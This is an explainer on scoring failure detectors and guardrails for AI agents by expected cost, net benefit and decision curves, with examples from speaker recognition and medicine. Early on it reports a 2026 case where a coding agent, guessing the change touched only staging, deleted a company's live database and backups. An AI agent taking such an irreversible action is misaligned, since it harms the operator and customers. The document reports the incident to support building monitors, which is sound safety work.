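# Severity-weighted and cost-sensitive scoring of failure detectors

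## What does a failure detector do, and why do its usual scores ignore harm?

A failure detector is any signal that flags, before an AI agent acts, that its proposed action is likely to go wrong. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that can edit files, call other software, change databases and send messages. Before acting, the agent often forecasts the result, either in its written reasoning or with a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will look after the action. The detector is meant to pick out the cases where that forecast is wrong. It can be the agent's own statement of confidence, a trained classifier, or a second model that reads the proposal. Researchers mostly grade detectors by counting the failures they catch and the harmless actions they stop, so misfiling a draft counts the same as destroying the only copy of a record.

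A case from April 2026 includes a failure, the harm it caused and an apparent forecast, but no failure detector. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, on its live infrastructure. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The model's later explanation, which the founder Jer Crane published, included a guess that the deletion would affect only staging, the test environment. Instead, a single call removed the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume. Customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, according to Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A three-month-old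 backup survived. All of this comes from the founder's side, and the forecast is the least certain part, because a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of what it computed beforehand.

Railway's interface carried out the call without asking for confirmation. A failure detector belongs between the call and its execution. It gives the proposed deletion a risk score, and a fixed rule holds the action for review if the score is at or above a threshold and lets it run otherwise. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind with two thresholds. Its world model estimates the risk of an immediate hazard and the risk that has built up over the steps so far, and the system then passes, holds or blocks the action. Lin, Yu and colleagues set both thresholds using only safe runs, to keep false alarms within a chosen limit, and do not factor in the harm a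 missed failure would cause.

The detector looks for harmful mispredictions, where the agent forecast an acceptable outcome but the action would cause harm. It can flag a harmful misprediction (a catch) or let it through (a miss). It can also flag a harmless action (a false alarm) or let it pass. Prevalence is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful mispredictions. Lowering the threshold for flagging turns some misses into catches and, usually, some harmless passes into false alarms. Each threshold gives one operating point, which consists of a miss rate (misses divided by all harmful mispredictions) and a false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by all harmless actions).

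Calibration is separate from how well a detector ranks actions. A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten actions with a score of 0.1 would do harm. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking.

### The standard scores

The usual scores are computed from four counts: catches (C), misses (M), false alarms (F) and harmless actions that pass (P). Accuracy is the share of right calls, (C + P) / (C + M + F + P). Recall is C / (C + M), or one minus the miss rate. Precision is C / (C + F), the share of flags that were right, and F1 combines precision and recall into 2C / (2C + M + F). All four scores depend on the threshold. Accuracy also implicitly weights both kinds of error equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking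 classifiers by accuracy amounts to ranking them by expected cost when a miss and a false alarm have the same cost. In the paper's example of criminal sentencing, this treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful misprediction gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless action. A value of 0.5 means the detector ranks them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

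Researchers in image classification, where failure detectors have been tested for longer, criticized AUROC for a reason unrelated to harm. A detector that changes the classifier it monitors also changes which predictions fail. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) observed that such a method could make the classifier worse, add some easily detected failures to its own test set, and get a higher AUROC as a result. The paper recommended AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. AURC is the failure rate among accepted predictions when only the most trusted fraction (the coverage) is accepted, averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

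Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a few failures with very high confidence can dominate AURC, enough to rank the worse of two systems first. Their replacement, AUGRC (the G is for "generalized"), divides the accepted failures by all cases, including the rejected ones, to give the average share of cases that end as undetected failures. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

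Both areas weight failures unequally, but they set the weight by the failure's place in the confidence ranking. Misfiling a draft with high confidence therefore counts for more than deleting an archive with low confidence, even though the deletion does more harm.

As researchers normally compute them, all these scores use two facts about each action: the detector's score or flag, and a label that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a detector catches a ruinous misprediction and misses a trivial one, swapping their consequences leaves every score unchanged. Only the risk-coverage areas can account for severity, because their definition starts from an error function that need not be 0 or 1. Traub and colleagues list the freedom to choose this function among their five requirements for a good metric, but note that the literature largely sticks to 0 and 1.

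### Current practice

Papers on agent uncertainty often cite irreversible harm as their motivation, then score detectors against a plain success label. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) opens with agents that make costly bookings and issue irreversible commands. Its pilot study tests three uncertainty signals on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by AUROC and by rank correlation with success. The AUROC values run from 0.468 to 0.685, several of them close to chance. The success label also doesn't record how harmful a failure is, so an agent that books nothing gets the same label as one that books the wrong flight and cannot get the money back.

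AUROC is nonetheless the usual score. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) adopts it as the field's standard and calls it a "threshold-independent, balanced measure". *GraphACM* (2026), which scores an agent by how consistently it acts over repeated attempts, reports an average AUROC of 0.811, against 0.769 for the agent's stated confidence. It counts a task as a success if at least half of ten attempts succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the agent's stated confidence at its final step reaches a mean AUROC of 0.85 over 15 pairings of model and benchmark. That is a good score, but the signal arrives after any irreversible action has already run.

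Some of this work makes the comparison fairer but still counts every failure equally. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that AUROC over pooled steps rises merely because some tasks are easy or some runs are nearly over, so it compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adds two measures that respond to calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed success rate within bands of confidence, and the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In both, the outcome is still only success or failure. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) find that most studies apply calibration error, AUROC, risk-coverage curves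 and the Brier score to the final answer. They also note that one irreversible action can rule out every good continuation of a run.

Guardrails that predict consequences are closest to the setting of this report, and their developers also count errors without weighting them by harm. *SafePred* (2026), which forecasts the effects of a computer-using agent's actions, reports 90.6% accuracy and a 4.5% false-positive rate for labelling steps safe or unsafe. Readers can't calculate the miss rate from these two figures without knowing the prevalence of unsafe steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) scores world-model predictions by accuracy, precision, recall and consistency, and finds that relying more heavily on the predictions does not steadily make an agent safer.

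For DreamGuard, Lin and colleagues report F1, the false-positive rate and a "safety rate", which is recall counted by run: the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail intervenes at all. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the safety rate was 72.92%, with 90.38% of task utility preserved. The safety rate would be the same whether the harm in the missed runs was trivial or ruinous. Lin and colleagues also record whether the first intervention comes before the first hazardous step, which matters a great deal when the step can't be undone, but that measure also weights every run equally.

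F1 depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe cases. On the benchmark ASSE-Security, a version of DreamGuard without its first training stage stopped every unsafe run and also 92% of the safe ones. Although it stopped nearly everything, its F1 was 70.3%, against 82.9% for the full system. The published rates imply that about half of the benchmark's runs are unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe, the same detector would have an F1 of about 4%.

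The habit extends well beyond agents. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among the papers with binary classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT, while AUROC appeared in 78.8% at CHIL. The model also looked for net cost and net benefit, two scores that assign explicit weights to errors, and each appeared in fewer than 25% of papers. A stronger model found the same pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the ranking of the scores is more reliable than the exact percentages.

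### Two invented detectors

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same from here on. An office agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful mispredictions, a prevalence of 2%. These fall into three severity tiers. The harm is minor in 160 cases, such as a misfiled draft. It is serious in 36, such as a week of overwritten bookings that staff can rebuild from other records. It is irreversible in 4, where the action destroys the only copy of a record. Two detectors, A and B, each run at one operating point, and a reviewer who sees a flagged harmful action always stops it.

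| | Cases | Caught by A | Caught by B | Cost of each miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 160 | 130 | 122 | 5 |
| Serious | 36 | 29 | 34 | 50 |
| Irreversible | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| All harmful mispredictions | 200 | 160 | 160 | |

Detector A raises 200 false alarms among the 9,800 harmless actions, and detector B raises 900. Each false alarm causes one needless review, which is the unit of cost. The last column gives the severity weight for each tier, which is the number of needless reviews that one miss counts as. A caught case counts as zero, following the convention in Flores and colleagues' cost model that perfect prediction is the zero point.

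Each detector has one operating point, so the three area scores are calculated from its yes-or-no output, with tied actions placed in random order.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 15.1% |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 90.6% |
| F1 | 57.1% | 25.4% |
| AUROC | 0.890 | 0.854 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.0044 | 0.0053 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.0024 | 0.0031 |

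The detectors tie on recall, and A leads on every other score. Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare, since a policy of flagging nothing would have an accuracy of 98.0%, higher than either detector. On these figures, a developer who could install only one detector would choose A, which would give reviewers 700 fewer needless reviews than the other.

Detectors A and B each miss 40 harmful mispredictions. B's misses are 38 minor and 2 serious. A's are 30 minor, 7 serious and 3 irreversible, so A may not be the better detector, since it misses three of the four actions that permanently destroy a record.

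## How does expected cost turn two kinds of error into one number?

To choose between detectors A and B, an evaluator has to decide how many needless reviews are as bad as one miss. To calculate expected cost, the evaluator writes that number down, multiplies the weight of each kind of error by how often the error happens, and adds the two products. The weights come from a cost matrix, a table with one cell for each combination of what the detector does and what the action would do.

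| | Action is harmless | Action would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector lets it run | Cost of a pass | Cost of a miss |
| Detector flags it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a catch |

### Which matrices make sense

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets two conditions for a reasonable cost matrix: a false alarm must cost more than a pass, and a miss must cost more than a catch. If only the first condition fails, the best policy is to flag everything. This could happen where someone already reads every proposed action, so a flag adds no work. If only the second fails, the best policy is to flag nothing. For example, if a warning arrives after the agent has deleted the record, a catch costs as much as a miss.

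Only the differences within each column affect the decision. An action is harmless or harmful before the detector scores it, so a flag can only turn a miss into a catch or a pass into a false alarm. Elkan notes that the best decisions stay the same if we multiply every entry by one positive number or add one constant to every entry. The two columns can also shift by different amounts. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, do this to turn a table of benefits (4 for a correct positive, 1 for a correct negative) into a table where a miss costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and right calls cost nothing. The decision then depends on one number, the cost ratio:

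R = (cost of a miss − cost of a catch) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a pass)

In the invented example, catches and passes already have zero cost, so the severity weights are differences of this kind. If a review takes one unit of time whether or not the flag is right, a weight of 5 for a misfiled draft represents 6 units of harm minus 1 unit for the review. This one-unit correction is negligible for a destroyed record.

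Elkan's example of a badly built cost matrix comes with a public dataset of German loan applicants. Lending to a customer who defaults costs 5, refusing one who would have repaid costs 1, and the other two cells are 0. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusal cells should be equal. The matrix counts a profit the bank never made (the 1) alongside money it lost (the 5). Elkan compares two groups of four customers. With one customer in each cell, the bank loses 4, and with four borrowers who all repay, it gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the matrix gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

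Elkan calls such a matrix "logically contradictory", but it can still be used to compare two detectors on the same test set. The error in the matrix adds 1 to the total cost for every customer who would repay, whatever the bank decides, so the difference between two lending rules tested on the same customers is still correct. The totals mislead when the groups contain different shares of defaulters, which for failure detectors means test sets with different prevalence of failures.

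### The formula and the best threshold

With right calls at zero, two cells remain. Misses make up prevalence × miss rate of all proposed actions, and false alarms make up (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate. Therefore:

Expected cost = prevalence × miss rate × miss cost + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × false-alarm cost

The unit is arbitrary. Here a false alarm costs 1. Flores and colleagues make the two costs add up to 1, and Millard and colleagues make them add up to 2, so a reader has to rescale before comparing figures across papers. (Net benefit, the quantity in a decision curve, is a rearrangement of the same formula.)

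The best threshold follows from considering a single action. Let q be the probability that it would do harm. Letting it run costs q × R on average, in units of one false alarm, and flagging it costs 1 − q. Flagging is at least as good when q × R ≥ 1 − q, which rearranges to:

q ≥ 1/(1 + R)

This threshold probability is 0.5 when R is 1, 0.1 when R is 9, and 0.01 when R is 99. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the detector should flag many actions that are probably fine. Elkan gives the example of a card company that sensibly refuses a large payment that is most likely legitimate. Prevalence doesn't appear in the threshold because q already reflects it. Where harm is rare, most actions have a low q.

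The derivation treats q as a real frequency, so it works only for calibrated scores. If R = 33, the threshold is 1/34, or about 0.029. If a detector halves every probability, an action that would do harm 4 times in 100 gets a score of 0.02 and runs, though the detector should have flagged it. Halving keeps the ranking intact, and a threshold of about 0.015 would restore the right decisions. Elkan recommends this kind of repair for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The repair is to find by experiment the score that corresponds to the threshold probability, which requires labelled cases that resemble those the detector will score in use.

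A developer can also build the cost ratio into training. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so in effect use a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of harmless training examples by 1/R moves that threshold to 1/(1 + R). With R = 33, the developer would keep one harmless example in 33. Elkan advised against this for Bayesian and decision-tree learners, on which rebalancing has little effect. He preferred to train on the data as they are and apply the threshold afterwards, which also lets the developer change the cost ratio without retraining.

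### A case from security operations

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the formula to a job much like a guardrail's. Analysts in a security operations centre decide whether to escalate an alert or close it. The paper sets the cost of a missed attack at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. Chowdhury and Tanvir trained two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, and treated each record in its test portion as an alert. They used fixed rules in place of analysts. The baseline rule escalated at a raw score of 0.5, while the cost-based rule first calibrated the scores and then escalated at 0.0909.

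| Model and rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw score, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated, 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, raw score, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, calibrated, 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The costs fall by 83% and 93%, and Chowdhury and Tanvir found that the cost-based rule was also better at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But the two rules differ in both calibration and threshold, and no condition applied 0.0909 to the raw scores, so we can't tell from the table how much each change contributed. The error counts suggest that miscalibration was a large part of the problem. For the random forest, misses and false alarms together fall from 39,434 to 18,084, so the cost-based rule would be better even if both errors cost the same. If the raw scores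 had been calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 would already have minimized that total, so the raw scores must have been much too low for many attacks.

The study also omits the simplest baseline, escalating every record, which has a cost of one unit per benign record. The logistic regression raised 20,396 false alarms, so the test set contains at least that many benign records, and the random forest's cost of 18,777 is therefore lower than the baseline's. The logistic regression's cost of 43,256 is lower only if the test set contains more than 43,256 benign records, and Chowdhury and Tanvir do not give that count.

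### Accuracy and F-beta as hidden cost ratios

Accuracy is the special case where R = 1. When both costs are 1, expected cost is one minus accuracy, and the best threshold is 0.5.

F-beta looks like a way to choose a different ratio. It extends F1 with a number β that makes misses count for more. With C catches, M misses and F false alarms, it is:

(1 + β²)C / ((1 + β²)C + β²M + F)

The cost ratio between a miss and a false alarm implied by F-beta depends on the detector's score as well as on β. Although β² multiplies misses and not false alarms, it is not the cost ratio, because catches also appear in the formula and every miss avoided is a catch gained. If a detector's F-beta is k, turning one miss into a catch leaves the score unchanged when it brings (1 + β²)/k − 1 extra false alarms. For F1, where β is 1, that is 2.5 false alarms for detector A and 6.9 for detector B. For F2, the figures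 are 6.25 and 10.6. A miss therefore counts for more false alarms in the detector that scores worse, and the person who chose β did not specify these ratios.

### Comparison with having no detector

An expected cost of 0.152 per action is easier to interpret when compared with the expected costs of two policies that need no detector. Flag-none misses every harmful misprediction, so its expected cost is prevalence × miss cost. Flag-all stops every harmless action, so its expected cost is (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm cost. NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a system's expected cost by the smaller of these two costs in its evaluations of speaker recognition. A result of 0 is perfect, and a result above 1 means that the system is worse than the better of the two policies.

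At equal costs, detector A's normalised cost is 1.2, because it makes 240 errors and flag-none makes 200. Flag-none and flag-all have the same expected cost when R equals (1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which is 49 at a prevalence of 2%. Above that ratio, flag-all has the lower expected cost, so it becomes the policy a detector has to beat.

### Published costs in speaker recognition

NIST has run these evaluations since 1996. The task is to decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording. A miss is failing to recognise the target speaker, and a false alarm is mistaking someone else for the target. NIST's detection cost is the expected-cost formula above. Entrants receive a plan in advance that gives the miss cost, the false-alarm cost and the prior (the assumed share of recordings in which the target speaks). NIST's report on the 2005 evaluation describes these parameters as "inherently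 application specific".

When the flag-none policy has the lower expected cost, the normalised cost is the miss rate plus a weight times the false-alarm rate. The weight is (false-alarm cost / miss cost) × (1 − prior) / prior. This weight has changed a great deal across the plans in NIST (2010), NIST (2012) and NIST (2021), and those NIST issued for 2018 and for a telephone-speech challenge in 2020.

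| Evaluation | Miss cost | False-alarm cost | Prior | Weight on false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 2012 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.001 | 99 and 999 |
| 2018, telephone | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 |
| 2018, audio from video | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 2020 challenge | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 99 and 19 |
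| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 |

The 2010 change made the false-alarm rate count about a hundred times as much relative to the miss rate. Under the old parameters, a false-alarm rate of about 10% cost as much as missing every target. Under the new ones, a rate of 0.1% cost that much. Entrants seem to have responded, since Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011) note in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* that many systems reduced their false-alarm rates. A published cost ratio, even a carelessly chosen one, affects what developers build as well as how their systems rank.

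The prior is also a declared assumption. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 2.2% of the audio test trials had the target speaker, but NIST scored them at priors of 1% and 5%. This works because the miss rate is measured only on trials with the target speaker and the false-alarm rate only on trials without. An evaluator of failure detectors can likewise measure both rates on a test set with many harmful cases, then calculate the score using the prevalence expected in use, though a wrong estimate of that prevalence will make the score wrong too.

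NIST reports two costs for each system. The "actual" cost uses a threshold chosen without using the answers, and the "minimum" cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. For the actual cost, entrants in 2010 made the yes-or-no decisions themselves, because NIST regarded setting the threshold as a necessary and difficult part of the task. Since 2012 they have instead submitted likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if someone else is. NIST then applies the threshold that follows from the costs and prior, which is the 1/(1 + R) rule expressed for likelihood ratios.

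The gap between the minimum and actual cost shows how much a badly placed threshold adds. If the minimum is low and the actual cost high, the system ranks cases well but needs recalibration. If both are high, no threshold will make the cost low. Entrants who know the parameters can keep the gap small. For a system built for the 2016 evaluation, *KU-ISPL Speaker Recognition Systems under Language mismatch condition* (2017) gives a minimum of 0.5651 and an actual cost of 0.5742 on development data, a difference of under 2%. But a small gap at one threshold doesn't guarantee a small gap at another. NIST gave this as a reason for combining two priors in 2012, and *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) plots both error rates across a range of thresholds.

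Some evaluations publish only the minimum cost. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker-verification challenge, sets both costs to 1 and the prior to 0.01 and reports the minimum as its secondary measure. The minimum is a fair test of ranking, but it uses the best threshold found after scoring. A guardrail's developer has to choose a threshold before the agent runs, so the actual cost is the relevant figure for a failure detector.

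### The two detectors at an average miss cost

The formula takes one miss cost, but the invented example has three severity weights. The simplest way to get a single cost is to average the weights over all the cases. The 160 minor cases would do 800 units of harm in total, the 36 serious cases 1,800, and the 4 irreversible cases 4,000. That is 6,600 units over 200 cases, or 33 per case, so R = 33.

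| Policy | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total | Per action | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 × 33 = 1,320 | 200 | 1,520 | 0.152 | 0.23 |
| Detector B | 40 × 33 = 1,320 | 900 | 2,220 | 0.222 | 0.34 |
| Flag-none | 200 × 33 = 6,600 | 0 | 6,600 | 0.660 | 1.00 |
| Flag-all | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 0.980 | 1.48 |

Both detectors are much better than having none, and A still has the lower total. Raising the cost ratio wouldn't help B, because each detector misses 40 cases and any single miss cost adds the same amount to both totals. A stays 700 units ahead, which is the difference in false alarms. Averaging hides the difference in severity by counting every miss as 33 units, even though the three destroyed records A misses cost 1,000 each and the 38 minor failures B misses cost 5 each.

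## What does net benefit measure, and how is a decision curve read?

Detector A has the lower expected cost at R = 33, but 33 is an average over invented weights, and a company protecting different records would use a different value of R. Medical researchers have the same problem, because doctors and patients disagree about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat a healthy person. Many researchers now calculate a score called net benefit at a range of cost ratios and plot the results as a decision curve.

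### The clinical problem

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) objected that researchers usually judged diagnostic models by accuracy measures, which leave out the consequences for patients. A full decision analysis includes them, but it often requires extra data and can be cumbersome when the model's output is a continuous risk. They wanted a method that needed only the data set used to test the model. They tried it on models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, a pair of glands next to the prostate.

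A model can rank patients well and still lead to worse decisions than treating everyone or no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) cites a model for deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy among those with raised PSA, a blood protein that can be a sign of prostate cancer at high levels. Using the model had a lower net benefit than performing biopsies on all of them, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer.

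Treating no one can also be the better policy. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a British test of two models of cardiovascular risk. At one widely used threshold, the long-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less, so doctors would have done at least as well by treating nobody. The other model, QRISK, was developed on British data and did better.

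The method is now common in medicine. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* counts over 1,500 papers from 2022 with the phrase "decision curve analysis" in their abstracts.

### From indifference to net benefit

The threshold probability p is, as before, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. Suppose a treatment brings a gain of B to a patient who has the disease and a loss of C to a patient who doesn't, both compared with leaving the patient alone. Then at p:

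p × B = (1 − p) × C, so C/B = p/(1 − p)

The cost ratio R is B/C. A doctor who would treat only when the risk is at least 10% implicitly judges a missed case to be nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

Now let the doctor treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least p. Among n patients, the treatment reaches TP who have the disease (true positives) and FP who don't (false positives). The total gain is B × TP − C × FP. Dividing by n and by B gives:

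Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

B and C have dropped out, so the researcher only needs to supply p. For failure detectors, TP is the number of failures caught and FP is the number of false alarms.

Net benefit is closely related to expected cost. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs R, then:

Net benefit = prevalence − expected cost / R

At any one threshold, the detector with the lower expected cost therefore has the higher net benefit. An expected cost of zero means perfect detection, while a net benefit of zero is what a doctor gets by treating nobody. Perfect detection has a net benefit equal to the prevalence, so good results can look tiny when the disease is rare. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, therefore suggest dividing net benefit by the prevalence. In one of their examples, with a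 prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 6%, a model's net benefit of 0.055 becomes 55% of the maximum, compared with 43% for treating everyone.

### A published curve in numbers

The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues contains a decision curve based on hypothetical data simple enough to check by hand. Of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 22 of these 25 men and in 50 of the other 75. Compared with a biopsy for every man, biopsying only the men who test positive would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss 3 high-grade cancers.

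The paper evaluates this exchange by how many men a urologist would be willing to biopsy to find one high-grade cancer. If the number is 10, nine unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each cancer found, p is 10%, and each unnecessary biopsy counts as 1/9 of a cancer found. The net benefit of the marker is then 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%, and that of a biopsy for everyone is 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%, so the marker is slightly worse than current practice. The table adds the results at thresholds of 5% and 20%, with the last row calculated from the same counts.

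| Threshold probability | Weight of an unnecessary biopsy | Biopsy all | Biopsy if marker positive | Biopsy none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 21.1% | 19.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 16.7% | 16.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 6.3% | 9.5% | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 16.4% is equivalent to finding 164 cancers in 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Many combinations of true and false positives give the same net benefit, just as many combinations of income and spending give the same profit.

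A decision curve plots such a table with the threshold probability on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. The line for "biopsy none" is flat at zero. The line for "biopsy all" starts at the prevalence, here 25%, and falls as unnecessary biopsies count for more, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A reader chooses a threshold and compares the heights of the lines there. The marker's line is below "biopsy all" up to a threshold of about 11% and above it from there to 20%. The graph ends at 20% on the grounds that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. The marker is therefore useful only to doctors and patients who are fairly reluctant to biopsy.

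The same graph includes a statistical model that gives each man a percentage risk. The model has the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so a urologist whose threshold is in that range should prefer it. Below 5%, its net benefit is slightly lower than that of biopsying everyone. The paper also reports the model's AUROC as 0.822 and its Brier score as 0.150, but nobody could tell from those two numbers whether to use it.

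Secin, Bianco and colleagues used the records of 1,406 men to test a European proposal that would have let many men with low-risk prostate cancer keep their seminal vesicles during surgery. Their analysis, *Decision curve analysis of the European Society of Urologic Oncology criteria*, favoured removing the vesicles from everyone if leaving cancer behind was at least 75 times as bad as removing healthy vesicles. When a missed cancer counts for that much more than an unnecessary removal, even a small share of missed cases is enough to make a selective rule worse than treating everyone.

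### How many tests buy one more true positive

Net benefit leaves out the burden of the test itself, which the test trade-off takes into account. The trade-off is 1 divided by the test's gain in net benefit over the best alternative, and it is the number of tests done for each extra true positive. At a threshold of 20%, the marker's gain over a biopsy for everyone is 0.095 − 0.0625 = 0.0325, so the trade-off is about 31. Using the marker makes sense if finding one more high-grade cancer, with no change in unnecessary biopsies, is worth testing 31 men.

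Vickers and colleagues also describe a more formal version, in which investigators ask doctors how many tests they would do to find one case if the test were perfect. For an MRI scan the answer might be about 30, so the investigators would subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from net benefit at every threshold. If the blood marker were as burdensome as that scan, this would cancel its entire gain at the 20% threshold.

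When the usual practice is to treat everyone, it can be easier to express the gain as treatments avoided. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of a hypothetical biopsy study with 10% prevalence, where using the model at a 10% threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancer. Expressing the gain this way changes the units but not which model is best.

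### Common misreadings

The threshold probability expresses a preference about the two kinds of error. Kerr and colleagues point out that anyone can draw a decision curve from a list of predicted risks and outcomes. That list contains no information about how bad a missed cancer is or how unpleasant a biopsy is, so an analyst can't work out the right threshold from it. Doctors have to settle on a threshold, or a range of thresholds, before they look at the curve.

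Choosing the threshold where the curve is highest leads to treating almost everyone. Net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, because each false positive counts for more, so the highest point tends to be near the left edge. Kerr and colleagues describe the opposite mistake of picking the region where the model is furthest above the two default lines, which tends to give thresholds that are too high. The 2019 guide paraphrases papers that made a similar error. They found that a model was superior at thresholds between 30% and 40% and concluded that patients should be treated if their risk was above 30% to 40%.

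Comparing heights at different thresholds is also a mistake, because a true positive is always worth 1 while the penalty for a false positive grows with p. If a detector's net benefit is 0.015 at one threshold and 0.011 at another, the difference doesn't mean it has become worse at detecting failures.

For the same reason, the area under a decision curve has no useful meaning. Millard and colleagues note that net benefit can be positive or negative, so the area cannot be interpreted as AUROC can. For a detector with a fixed operating point and at least one false alarm, the area over the whole axis is minus infinity, because p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. Cutting the axis off at a plausible maximum makes the area finite, but it then depends on the cut-off and weights every threshold in the range equally. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete,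 2016) proposes weighting the thresholds when two curves cross, so that neither model is best throughout. The quality of the resulting score depends on the weights, which again have to come from outside the curve.

Most published papers seem to avoid these errors. *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors* (Capogrosso, 2019) reports that 92% of the reviewed studies interpreted their curves correctly.

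### Poor calibration lowers the curve

For a model that gives probabilities, the researcher recounts the true and false positives at every threshold p, treating patients whose predicted risk is at least p as positive. Predictions that are too low or too high put patients on the wrong side of the threshold. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a model divides every prediction by ten, so a man with a 40% risk of high-grade cancer is told his risk is 4% and reasonably declines the biopsy.

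Overestimating risk is also harmful. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, the threshold is 6% and the model doubles everyone's risk. Patients with a predicted risk between 6% and 12% are therefore treated, although their true risk is between 3% and 6%. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 9% and a true risk of 4.5%, 45 have the disease and 955 don't. At a threshold of 6%, 955 false positives count as much as 61 true positives, so treating all 1,000 patients lowers the total by the equivalent of 16 true positives.

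At a single threshold, an error in the predicted probability lowers net benefit only if it moves a patient across the threshold. With the threshold p at 10%, a patient whose true risk is 60% gets a biopsy whether the model predicts 60% or 30%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the stronger claim that any difference between the true and the predicted probability lowers net benefit, which is an overstatement at a single threshold.

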